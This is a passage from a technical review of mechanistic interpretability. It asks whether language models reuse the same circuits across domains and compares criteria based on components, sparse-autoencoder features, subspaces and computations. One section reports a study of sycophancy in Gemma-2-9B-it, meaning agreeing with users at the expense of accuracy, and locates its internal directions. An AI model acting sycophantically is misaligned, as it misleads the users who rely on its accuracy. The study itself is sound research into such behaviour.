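The overlap depended heavily on the SAE. With a TopK SAE, copying and label matching had a Jaccard overlap of 0.40, the highest for any pair of tasks. With a standard ReLU SAE, the highest overlap was 0.13, between label matching and rule completion. These scores are hard to compare as measures of reuse because the feature sets differed so much in size. The TopK sets had 5 and 9 features, so an overlap of 0.40 means they shared four. The ReLU sets had 25 and 78, so 0.13 means they shared about twelve. Even if the larger ReLU set had contained all of the smaller one, the score would have been only 0.32.

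Hoang and colleagues then removed each task's whole set of features and compared the damage with the effect of removing 20 random sets of equal size and similar activity. Removing nine TopK features lowered accuracy on label matching from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the random sets left it at 93.6% on average. The targeted sets did more damage than the random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. But the experiment doesn't isolate the shared features, so the features unique to each task could have caused most of the loss.

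### Features that respond to words

Written reasoning has a recognisable style, which may explain why some features appear to track reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out to test this. They required a genuine reasoning feature to

- be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text;
- stay inactive on other text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore";
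- stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

They also gave a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to favour style. Suppose every reasoning passage contains the same cue, such as the word "wait", which adds an amount a along one direction. The reasoning takes a different form each time, so it adds a random vector of typical length b, spread over many other directions. Even if the SAE has the right directions, the sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero.

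With a = b = 1, λ = 0.6 and 100 directions for the reasoning, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.7. The reasoning coefficients are typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.3, so nearly all of them are set to zero. Under Ma and colleagues' bound, less than 0.3% of the reasoning part's squared length remains on average. They present this model as motivation for the experiments, not as a description of how real SAEs train.

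The main experiments used two Gemma-3 models and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning text came from s1K, which has 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and from General Inquiry CoT, which has reasoned answers to questions in many domains. The comparison text came from the Pile, a large general collection. For each of 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between the reasoning and comparison text.

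They first found the words that activated each feature most strongly, and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages from the Pile. A reasoning feature should barely react to this, because inserting "therefore" into a recipe doesn't turn it into an argument. But between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active. The share was lowest for mathematics in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, and even there the candidates' average activity rose from 417 to 550, almost the level on real reasoning text (558).

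The range of 45% to 90% is somewhat generous. It includes shifts as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and it is based on whichever insertion method affected each feature most. If we count only shifts of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range is 23% to 66%.

For features that did not respond to inserted words, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. It proposed what a feature might detect, wrote non-reasoning text with that pattern, and reworded reasoning passages that had activated the feature. Non-reasoning text was a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on reasoning text, and a reworded passage was one if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

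None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any of another 117 from three other models. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

Ma and colleagues also compared the candidates from the two reasoning datasets, which bears more directly on reuse across domains. In the Gemma-3 models, 11 to 32 of the 100 features appeared on both lists, a Jaccard overlap of 0.058 to 0.190. This is well above chance, since two random selections of 100 from a dictionary of 16,384 would share fewer than one feature on average. However, the shared features that the researchers tested for counterexamples detected patterns such as mathematical notation, formal connectives and phrases about one's own thinking.

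High overlap can be just as uninformative. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average Jaccard overlap of 0.906 across nine tasks, but only 50 of the dictionary's 4,096 features were ever active, so any two tasks would have to use mostly the same ones.

These results cast serious doubt on claims that rest on a feature being more active when a model reasons. They are weaker evidence that language models have no features for reasoning. The search for counterexamples was adversarial, so a feature that responds to checking in most wordings could fail it and still be useful to the model. Comparing reasoning with general text also favours features for style. The matched pairs of valid and faulty steps used in patching would be a fairer way to find a checking feature, because the steps in each pair share almost all their words.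 Ma and colleagues note that reasoning may be distributed over many features, in which case testing features one at a time would miss it.

### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

Suppose someone finds a checking feature that passes these tests in both proofs and programs. A larger dictionary trained on the same model may instead have one feature for checking proofs and another for checking programs, a change known as *feature splitting*. Under the feature criterion, the evidence would then support the parallel hypothesis instead of the shared one, even though the language model is the same.

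*Feature absorption* leaves the general feature in place, but that feature no longer activates on some of the inputs it should cover. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite an example from Chanin and colleagues in which a feature for words beginning with L can stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific feature for "lion" is active instead. Similarly, a checking feature might be inactive on programs because a feature for testing code had absorbed its role there. The checking feature would then wrongly appear to be limited to mathematics.

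The sparsity penalty encourages both effects. Suppose "checking" and "code" are perpendicular directions and a passage has each with strength 1. Two features, one for each direction, represent this with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with strength √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors giving a frequent combination its own feature, and a larger dictionary has room for more such features.

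Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis, meaning a single complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. One of their reasons, as Paulo and Belrose summarise it, is that an SAE trained on the features of another SAE can decompose them into other features.

Even SAEs with the same dictionary size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same MLP block of Pythia-160M, a small research model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features to maximize the average similarity between partners, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on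 Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Training more SAEs helped only a little. With nine, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any other. At least one of the unmatched features was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training and the standard ReLU design increased overlap.

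The features an SAE finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match in the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. But the SAE trained on the smallest sample reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on all the data. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that another SAE would find the same features.

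These figures are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which says that training should recover the true directions from any local optimum. Paulo and Belrose think the SAE loss has many local optima with different features. Either the activations of real models do not meet the theorem's conditions, or training does not run as far as the theorem assumes.

Mathematics and code can be compared using a single dictionary, which avoids the need to match features, though a dictionary trained with another seed might give a different overlap. Comparing two models that have separate dictionaries is riskier. If 58% of features can fail to match when the model hasn't changed, a low match between a model before and after reinforcement learning is poor evidence that training changed the mechanism.

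### Matching by direction, effect or group

In response, defenders of the feature criterion can match features by decoder direction, as Paulo and Belrose did, instead of by their place in a list. But a good match in direction doesn't guarantee that a feature has any causal effect. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), 9% of the features an excellent SAE recovered were causally inert, as were up to 77% of those a poor one recovered. Some of the inert features matched the expected direction almost perfectly.

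It therefore seems better to compare features by their causal effects. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) describes a study of spatial reasoning in which researchers ranked features by their estimated influence on the answer. Accuracy fell steadily as they removed more of the highest-ranked features. However, it is hard to decide which effects should match. When Hoang and colleagues removed individual features in many contexts, removing those for copying and rule-following rarely shifted the model's output in a consistent direction. We would expect this because the word to be copied is different each time. A checking feature could likewise make "invalid" more likely after a proof and a corrected line more likely after a program. Researchers would need to compare its effect on whether the model accepts a faulty step, not on particular words.

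Using dictionaries of several sizes would help detect splitting. If one checking feature divides in two as the dictionary grows, we can test whether the new features still share a direction and whether each affects checking in the other's domain. A strict similarity threshold could miss a shared direction. In the example above, "checking proofs" and "checking code" would have a cosine of only 0.5 even though the checking part was identical, so they would count as different features under Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7.

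This is a reason to compare groups of features instead of single ones. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that features that change with the seed carry little of the signal and cluster in small subspaces that recur from one SAE to the next. If that holds generally, different SAEs identify largely the same parts of activation space as being in use, but divide them into features differently. But a researcher who compares groups by the space they cover no longer needs the individual features to match, and has in effect adopted the subspace criterion.

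## The view that the same circuit means the same directions inside components

Under the subspace criterion, two domains share a mechanism if the components involved read from and write to the same set of directions in both. The argument for this criterion starts from the limits on what a head can read and write. A stream vector in GPT-2 Small has 768 entries, but a head's query has only 64, so the query depends only on the part of the vector in a 64-dimensional subspace. The same limit applies to the keys, the values and what the head writes back. If the signals for proofs and programs lie along different directions within these subspaces, one head can handle them separately.

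Matching directions also matter for later components. Because their weights are fixed, a component that reads a direction picks up any signal along it, whatever kind of text produced the signal. If "this step is wrong" lies along the same direction in proofs and programs, any later component that reads this direction can respond to errors in both. We can test this by copying the signal from a faulty proof into a run on a correct program and checking whether the model then rejects the program. If it did so only when we also copied a domain marker, the result would favour the domain-gated hypothesis.

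On this view, a shared head is not enough for reuse. Heads are also the wrong unit to count, because several can write along the same direction.

### Directions from a head's own weights

One way to find directions is to take them from the weights. Let x be the stream vector at the present position and y the one at an earlier position. Before scaling and normalisation, the attention score is

q · k = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y.

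*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength σ. For a head in GPT-2 Small this gives

q · k = σ₁(u₁ · x)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(u₂ · x)(v₂ · y) + … + σ₆₄(u₆₄ · x)(v₆₄ · y),

where the u directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the v directions. A term contributes only if x extends along its u and y along its v, so the head's attention is the sum of up to 64 separate matching rules. The product W_O W_V breaks up in the same way, into terms that each read along one direction and write along another.

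Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied SVD to the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small. They gave each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while using as few directions as possible. For the indirect-object task they kept about 9% of the directions, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. For choosing "he" or "she" they kept about 3%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. The result was worse for choosing a later number, where keeping about 5% of the directions gave an exact-match score of 0.33.

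They then examined head 9.6, one of the mover heads for the indirect-object task, and described three of its directions:

- the 1st is strongly active on the first token of a text and hardly at all elsewhere;
- the 7th separates names (3.52 on average) from words for actions (−4.44);
- the 28th responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention, as with "Kevin" (5.22, then 2.07).

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head carries out several independent computations. The first direction seems unrelated to copying names, and a head in layer 10 has a similar one. But the other two could belong to a single function, because a head that copies names has to recognise them. Most of the evidence also concerns when each direction is active, and the researchers acknowledge that each direction's causal role is still an open question.

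SVD also has a more general limitation as a remedy for superposition, because its directions are always perpendicular, while directions in superposition overlap. If a head performed two functions along directions 60 degrees apart, SVD could not return both.

Even so, the singular directions seem to be useful units for attention. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, studied the same model on the indirect-object task. They discarded the largest set of terms that together added nothing to an attention score. Typically 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. Because the relevant terms also depended on the input, a head could use different terms for two proofs as well as for a proof and a program. A comparison between domains therefore needs the variation within each domain as a baseline.

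### Directions from a learned rotation

The alternative is to search for directions by their effect on the model's answer. Geiger and colleagues introduced the standard method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS). The experimenter first decides what the directions should encode, such as the result of a sum, and then

1. runs the model on a base prompt ("17 + 14 =") and a donor prompt ("17 + 35 ="), saving the activations h_b and h_d at one layer;
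2. chooses k perpendicular directions of length 1 as the columns of a matrix R;
3. replaces the base activation's coordinates along these directions with the donor's, and leaves the rest alone:

   h′ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_d − Rᵀh_b);

4. lets the model continue, and counts the swap as a success if it answers 52 instead of 31;
5. adjusts R by gradient descent, with the model's own weights fixed, so that more swaps succeed.

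This is an interchange intervention on a subspace instead of a whole component. Researchers speak of a learned rotation because the columns of R are some of the axes of a rotated coordinate system. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer.

DAS can find directions at any angle, so it avoids one problem with SVD. However, it finds directions only for variables the experimenter has thought of, and it selects them for their effect on the output, which doesn't guarantee that the model normally uses them.

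### Principal angles

Once we have one subspace for proofs and another for programs, we need to measure how close they are. We can't do this by counting shared directions, because two planes in a high-dimensional space can be very close without sharing any direction.

Researchers use *principal angles* instead. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. For example, a floor and a ramp that rises at 30 degrees are both two-dimensional. They share the line where they meet, so the first principal angle is 0. The second is 30 degrees, the angle between the ramp and the floor measured perpendicular to that line. To calculate the angles, we put perpendicular unit directions for each subspace into the columns of U and U′. The singular values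 of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the angles, here 1 and 0.87.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add up the squared cosines. The floor and ramp score 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 out of a possible 2. If both subspaces were spanned by axes from one common set, the score would be the number of axes they shared, like the numerator of Jaccard overlap. The score also needs a chance baseline, since two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space score about 5.3 on average (64²/768).

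In GPT-2 Small, this measure identified known connections in the indirect-object circuit, such as the one from inhibition head 8.10 to mover head 9.6. But Yamagiwa and colleagues calculate it from weights, which are the same for every prompt. To compare domains, we would need to estimate one set of subspaces from proofs and another from programs.

Two domains can share a subspace exactly, with all principal angles zero, and still use it differently. Suppose a model represents valid proof steps at (1, 0) in a plane and faulty ones at (0, 1), but does the reverse for program steps. Copying the coordinates of a valid proof step into a program step would then encode the program step as faulty.

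### How much the coordinates may differ

Two domains can count as sharing a subspace under stricter or looser standards. The strictest requires the same directions with the same values along them. A looser standard allows a rotation, which can move the whole arrangement of values to other directions but preserves the distances between them. The loosest allows any map from one domain's activations to the other's.

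If numbers form the same pattern in two domains, the model arguably represents them in the same way, even if one pattern is rotated relative to the other. The reason to treat the rotated version as different is that a later component reads fixed directions and would need different weights to read it. Common similarity measures such as representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) cannot distinguish identical directions from rotated ones, because they compare the relations among activations, which a rotation leaves unchanged.

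In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used interventions to separate them. Their main model was Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that accepts text and images. They gave it additions and subtractions, each as text and as a picture of the same expression. For each of the four conditions, they used DAS to learn a 22-dimensional subspace of the residual stream at layer 43 of 48. Swaps there produced the donor's full answer 69% to 86% of the time.

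They then took the subspace learned in condition A and used it for swaps between prompts from condition B. Their *transfer ratio* compares its accuracy with that of B's own subspace and a random one:

τ(A → B) = (accuracy with A's subspace − accuracy with a random subspace) / (accuracy with B's subspace − accuracy with a random subspace).

If B's own subspace succeeds 80% of the time, A's succeeds 40% of the time and a random one never does, then τ is 0.5, or 50%. On average, τ was 77.3% when only the operation changed and the input format (text or image) stayed the same. When the input changed between text and image, τ averaged 45.5%, with individual pairs ranging from 23.4% to 69.2%. Subspaces learned from images worked better in text (57.7%) than subspaces learned from text did in images (33.4%).

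The researchers then tested whether a simple map could correct for the difference. They took the change in coordinates that turns one number into another in condition A, mapped it into the subspace for condition B, and applied it there. They fitted each map on some expressions and tested it on others. The table gives the average recovery between text and images for the same operation. The number of adjustable values in each map follows from the 22 dimensions.

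| What may differ | Adjustable values | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct reuse) | 0 | 53.2% |
| A rotation | 231 | 71.8% |
| A rotation and one overall scale | 232 | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 484 | 96.3% |

The scale matters because changes between numbers were smaller for images, by a factor of about 0.65. Maps also combined well. Using one map to change the modality and another to change the operation recovered 79.9%, compared with 80.7% for a single map fitted directly to both changes.

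By the strict criterion, then, arithmetic in text and in images shares only part of its subspace. If we allow a scaled rotation, the two look like one representation. The need for a rotation is not itself evidence that the directions differ, because DAS determines a subspace but not the axes within it. We would have to match the axes even if the two subspaces were identical. Direct reuse is incomplete, which is evidence that the directions differ, but it is not conclusive either. There may be a subspace that works for both text and images, which DAS would not necessarily find when trained on only one of them. Training on both together would test this.

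The rotation shows that differences between numbers form nearly the same pattern in the two conditions, but not that the model can use this similarity, because the experimenter performs the rotation and writes the result into directions already known to work.

A shared output vocabulary could also explain some of the transfer, since all four conditions end in the same ten digits. When Juan and colleagues removed the directions that the output layer uses to tell digits apart, swap accuracy fell from at least 69% to below 1%. But the 13 remaining directions still encoded the number. For pairs such as 52 and 57, swapping only those directions left the first digit unchanged and changed the second to the donor's in 77.6% of cases. A study of checking would need a similar control, because proofs and programs might share only a direction for writing the word "invalid".

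### Transplants between months and hours

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, ran a stricter test by moving activations themselves from one domain to another. In a typical prompt, a conference runs from January to March, and the model must name the month that is the same length of time after May. It has to infer the interval from the first two months and add it to the third. Parallel prompts used hours of the day.

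The researchers averaged activations over all combinations of three months to separate the part of the activations that depends jointly on the first two months from the part that depends jointly on all three. The two-month part varies with the interval, and the three-month part varies with the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the interval part did the most damage around layers 15 to 17, and the answer part became important from about layer 18.

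The researchers removed the interval part from prompts about months and inserted the corresponding part from prompts about hours. This generally restored some of the lost accuracy without any alignment, though it worked less well from months to hours in Llama models. Direct transplants of the answer part were much less consistent across models and domains. The researchers then fitted a rotation between the main directions in the two domains, 11 in each for months and hours. Alignment improved the transplants of both parts, especially the answer part, but the amount of recovery still varied.

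These results suggest that two domains can share directions at one stage of a task but not at the next. The model may compute the interval in a common form and then express the answer along directions specific to months or hours. Similarly, when the model checks a step, it might use the same subspace in both domains to compare the step with what should follow, but a different subspace in each domain for the verdict.

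The held-out prompts are a fairly easy test of the rotation, because they changed the names, events and dates but reused the same months and hours. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since a rotation in 11 dimensions has only 55 adjustable values. A more important limitation is that months and hours are both cycles of twelve, so they are much more alike than proofs and programs are.

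### A case where heads and subspaces disagree

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared both units in a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They prompted Gemma-2-9B-it to agree for three reasons: warmth, a wish for approval, and avoidance of conflict. For each of 948 situations, they subtracted the activation under a neutral prompt from the activation under each of these prompts to isolate the effect of the reason.

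The three modes used largely the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered selectively for the warmth mode and none did for the other two. But the approval mode was the most concentrated in a subspace. Adding its eight main directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the change in behaviour, compared with 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Looking for dedicated heads therefore singles out a different mode than looking for a compact subspace.

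The principal angles between the subspaces at layer 18 were close to zero for the leading directions, which suggests that the three modes share a common direction for sycophancy, with smaller differences between them. A classifier could tell the modes apart perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but this doesn't show three separate mechanisms, because the modes could differ only in their values along the same direction.

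Removing a mode's directions changed the output less than 7% as much as removing the layer's whole activation did. So the directions are enough to produce most of the approval behaviour but hardly necessary for it. Jain and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. The result could also mean that adding the directions activates a route the model doesn't normally use, which is the main objection to subspace interventions.

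### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and later components read only the second. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). The first coordinate is called *disconnected* because it differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second is called *dormant* because it could affect the output but is zero for both prompts.

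Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections on v are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, so the patch adds √2 times v:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt, and the output changes. If the output moves towards A's answer, v will seem to encode the difference between A and B, even though replacing B's whole activation with A's gives (1, 0) and has no effect on the output.

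This can easily happen in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix W₂ maps 3,072 neuron values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on one of these blocks and found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names in the indirect-object task, although earlier work had found the block's role negligible. They found a similar illusion in factual recall.

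In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces. This is a reason not to dismiss every direction with a disconnected part. But the two-coordinate example still shows that a successful swap doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction.

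Claims about reuse are likely to err by overstating how much is shared. Patching a dormant direction that leads to "invalid" could have the same effect in proofs and programs, even if neither kind of checking normally uses that direction, because the same output layer follows both. One check is to patch the whole component as well. Another is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again. In the example, removing that part leaves only the second coordinate, which is zero on both prompts, so the effect disappears.

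Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for name position in the residual stream that passed further mechanistic tests, and they argue that patching there is less prone to the illusion. The experiments on arithmetic, months and hours all intervened in the residual stream.

### Why the alignment map needs a limit

Allowing any map between two domains would make almost every claim of sharing true. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result about matching networks to algorithms, using maps that can transform a layer's activations in any reversible way before a swap. If different inputs always give different activations, and the later layers can produce every required output, then for any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network, one of these maps matches the two perfectly.

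Roughly, this works because a sufficiently flexible map can itself do the computation that the experimenter meant to find in the network. It can identify each input from its activation, put the algorithm's intermediate value in chosen coordinates and, after the swap, turn the result into an activation that leads to the right output.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this is also a practical problem. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task, so a model can get a perfect score without having learned anything.

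Allowing only linear maps avoids this result, but it assumes that models represent the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they represent some information non-linearly. If a model stored its verdict on a proof non-linearly, a linear search could miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

We can still compare how complex a map has to be. In one set of experiments, the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as the models trained. In the arithmetic study, a scaled rotation recovered most of the effect, which is better evidence of a common structure than the same recovery from a large non-linear map would be. For proofs and programs, researchers could choose the permitted maps in advance and also test them on an untrained copy of the model. If a map worked equally well there, the apparent sharing would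 come from the map rather than from anything the model had learned.

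## The view that the same circuit means the same computation, wherever it lies

Under the component, feature and subspace criteria, sameness depends on where in the network a mechanism lies. Supporters of the computation criterion hold that location doesn't matter, and that two domains share a mechanism if the model carries out the same steps on the same kinds of intermediate result in both, whichever weights it uses.

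The best argument for this view is that later layers read the heads' outputs only as a sum in the residual stream. If two heads each write half of a signal, later layers receive exactly what they would have received from one head writing all of it. A model's designers fix the number of heads before training, and nothing in the loss favours keeping an operation within one head. The component criterion also seemed to give the wrong answer in GPT-2 XL, where the indirect-object and coloured-objects tasks relied on different heads with similar roles.

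An interchange intervention tests this view in practice by replacing an intermediate result in the model's work on a program with the corresponding result from its work on a proof. If the computation is the same, the substituted result should serve the same function, with at most a simple translation.

### Many small circuits in one set of weights

Superposition strengthens the case against counting components, because computations can share weights much as features share dimensions. Bushnaq and Mendel argued in 2024 that one large network can hold many small ones, each solving its own task.

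Suppose each small network uses n neurons per MLP layer and m dimensions of the residual stream, and the large network has d₁ neurons per layer and d₀ dimensions. If every neuron in the large network belonged to only one small network, there would be room for d₁/n of them. Bushnaq and Mendel's estimate is much higher:

number of small networks ≈ d₀d₁ / (mn).

An MLP weight matrix has d₀d₁ entries in the large network and mn in a small one, so the number of small networks the large one can hold grows with its number of parameters, not its number of neurons or heads. For a network as wide as GPT-2 Small (d₀ = 768, d₁ = 3,072) and small networks with n = m = 10, counting by neurons gives about 300 small networks, and counting by parameters gives about 23,600. Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates because they leave out constant factors.

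Roughly, the construction copies each neuron of a small network onto a random set of neurons in the large one and reads its value by averaging over that set. The sets can overlap. With 1,000 neurons in the large network and sets of 50, two sets share 2.5 neurons on average, so a neuron from another small network that is active with strength 1 adds about 0.05 to the average. One or two such neurons have little effect, but 20 would add about 1, as much as the signal. The construction therefore works only if each input uses few of the small networks and each of those can tolerate some noise. Language plausibly meets the first condition, since processing a page of Python uses little of what a model has learned about French verbs.

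In such a network, nearly every neuron would be polysemantic, and a single layer of a small network might be spread across several layers of the large one. The large network could use all the same neurons for proofs and programs while running separate small networks for each. It may still be possible to separate the operations by dividing up the weights, because a network can't have more independent operations than parameters, even though it can have more features than activation dimensions.

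The argument shows what weights can hold, but not what training finds. Training seemed to have found a solution of this kind in a toy model by Braun and colleagues (2025), which appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the model's success to something else.

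A network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest has an average loss of 0.0833 per function. The toy model had a lower loss than this on sparse inputs, but its residual stream used a fixed random embedding with overlapping directions, so a little of every input leaked into the other outputs. In effect, the neurons had to learn ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A model trained with the mixing also returned to a loss of 0.0833 as soon as they continued its training without the mixing.

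They did not fully explain the trained model. Weights they derived from M alone also beat the simple baseline, but had a higher loss than the trained weights. Their result does not undermine Bushnaq and Mendel's construction, but it removes one of the examples of training producing anything like it.

### Independent computations that share heads

It is hard to tell whether heads in a language model share computations, because nobody knows what the true computations are. A head with no clear function may be polysemantic or part of a distributed circuit, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong unit. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, avoids this problem by using training data for which the right computation is known in advance.

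The data come from *factored processes*, in which several hidden processes jointly produce one sequence of tokens. To predict the next token, a transformer has to keep a separate running estimate of the state of each process, and researchers can calculate how each new token should change each estimate. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that the activations for different processes occupy almost the same dimensions at the start of training, but by the end each process has its own subspace, orthogonal to the others.

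*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that the attention heads need not divide up in the same way, into groups that each handle one process. The model only has to get the total update for each process right, so it can distribute the work among heads in many ways.

A simple case shows how. Suppose the estimate for process A should depend on a token t positions back with weight 0.7ᵗ, and the estimate for process B with weight (−0.7)ᵗ, which alternates in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't supply the whole update for B. Two heads can supply the updates for both processes:

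| Positions back | Weight for A | Weight for B | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |

Head 1 adds its output to both subspaces. Head 2 adds its output to A's subspace and subtracts it from B's, so A receives the sum of the two outputs and B receives head 1's output minus head 2's. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the numbers in the table are relative, and the output matrices correct the scale. Neither head is specific to A or B, and ablating either one damages both estimates.

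The paper measures such cases with *effective subspace attention*, which is roughly each head's attention to a position times the amount that the head's value and output matrices carry into a given subspace, summed over all heads. In the example, the effective attention to the previous token is 0.7 for A and −0.7 for B, although no single head's attention pattern matches B's update.

In the trained transformers, some heads specialised in one process, some combined to update one process, and some contributed to several. The pattern depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the generating process, which determines how the influence of earlier tokens fades. The processes are independent by design, so a high overlap of heads here is not evidence of shared reasoning. It is not yet known how often language models develop similar arrangements.

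### Units that cross head boundaries

If one operation can be spread across several heads, researchers need a unit of analysis that can also span several heads. *Attention superposition* is the idea that attention layers contain more operations than heads, and that these operations overlap. Jermyn and colleagues constructed an example in 2024 with five operations in two heads. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, two heads jointly solve a task that requires information from several earlier tokens. What the model copies from a token one head attends to depends on other tokens that head does not attend to, so neither head's attention pattern alone explains the answer.

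He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for such operations in language models. Their method, *low-rank sparse attention*, trains a substitute for each attention layer, much as a transcoder substitutes for an MLP block. The substitute has thousands of small attention units, and each one reads along a single direction w_v and writes along a single direction w_o. At position i, a unit has the activation

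z_i = A_i1(w_v · x₁) + A_i2(w_v · x₂) + … + A_ii(w_v · x_i),

where A_ij is its attention from position i to position j, and it adds z_i w_o to the output. Only the units with the largest activations contribute. In Pythia-160M, each layer has 12 heads, and its substitute has about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active per token.

About 25% of the learned units do work that the original model spreads over several heads. One unit predicts "you" when the text repeats a phrase containing that word, and He and colleagues found that two heads in layer 5 share this function almost equally. Both are induction heads, so comparing head roles would have led toward the correct conclusion in this case.

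The units can also be more specific than heads. When Llama-3.1-8B is given "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and one to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. One could test whether a model reuses these steps for sums inside program code by comparing the units directly.

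The 25% count means that about three quarters of the units do not spread over several heads, so the head is often a reasonable approximation. The count also describes the substitute layer, which learns to imitate the original and may divide its work differently. Groups of units must share query and key weights to keep the substitute layer manageable in size, and some of these groups have no clear common meaning.

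*Parameter decomposition* divides up the model's own weights instead of training a substitute. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

where each piece reads along one direction v and writes along one direction u. Unlike the directions from singular value decomposition, these need not be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate operations in superposition.

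Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues choose among them by training the pieces so that as few as possible matter on any one input, and so that the others can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. They test this with an adversarial search for the combinations that change the output most. The search should detect a piece that still affects the output, even if removing it in a random combination happened to make no difference.

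They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. A layer's query matrix stacks the query matrices of all its heads, so one piece can read a direction from the stream and contribute to the queries of every head. Most query and key pieces had weight in every head. For example, one query piece responds to some forms of verbs such as "to be", and together with a particular key piece it detects "it" followed by such a verb, as in "it is".

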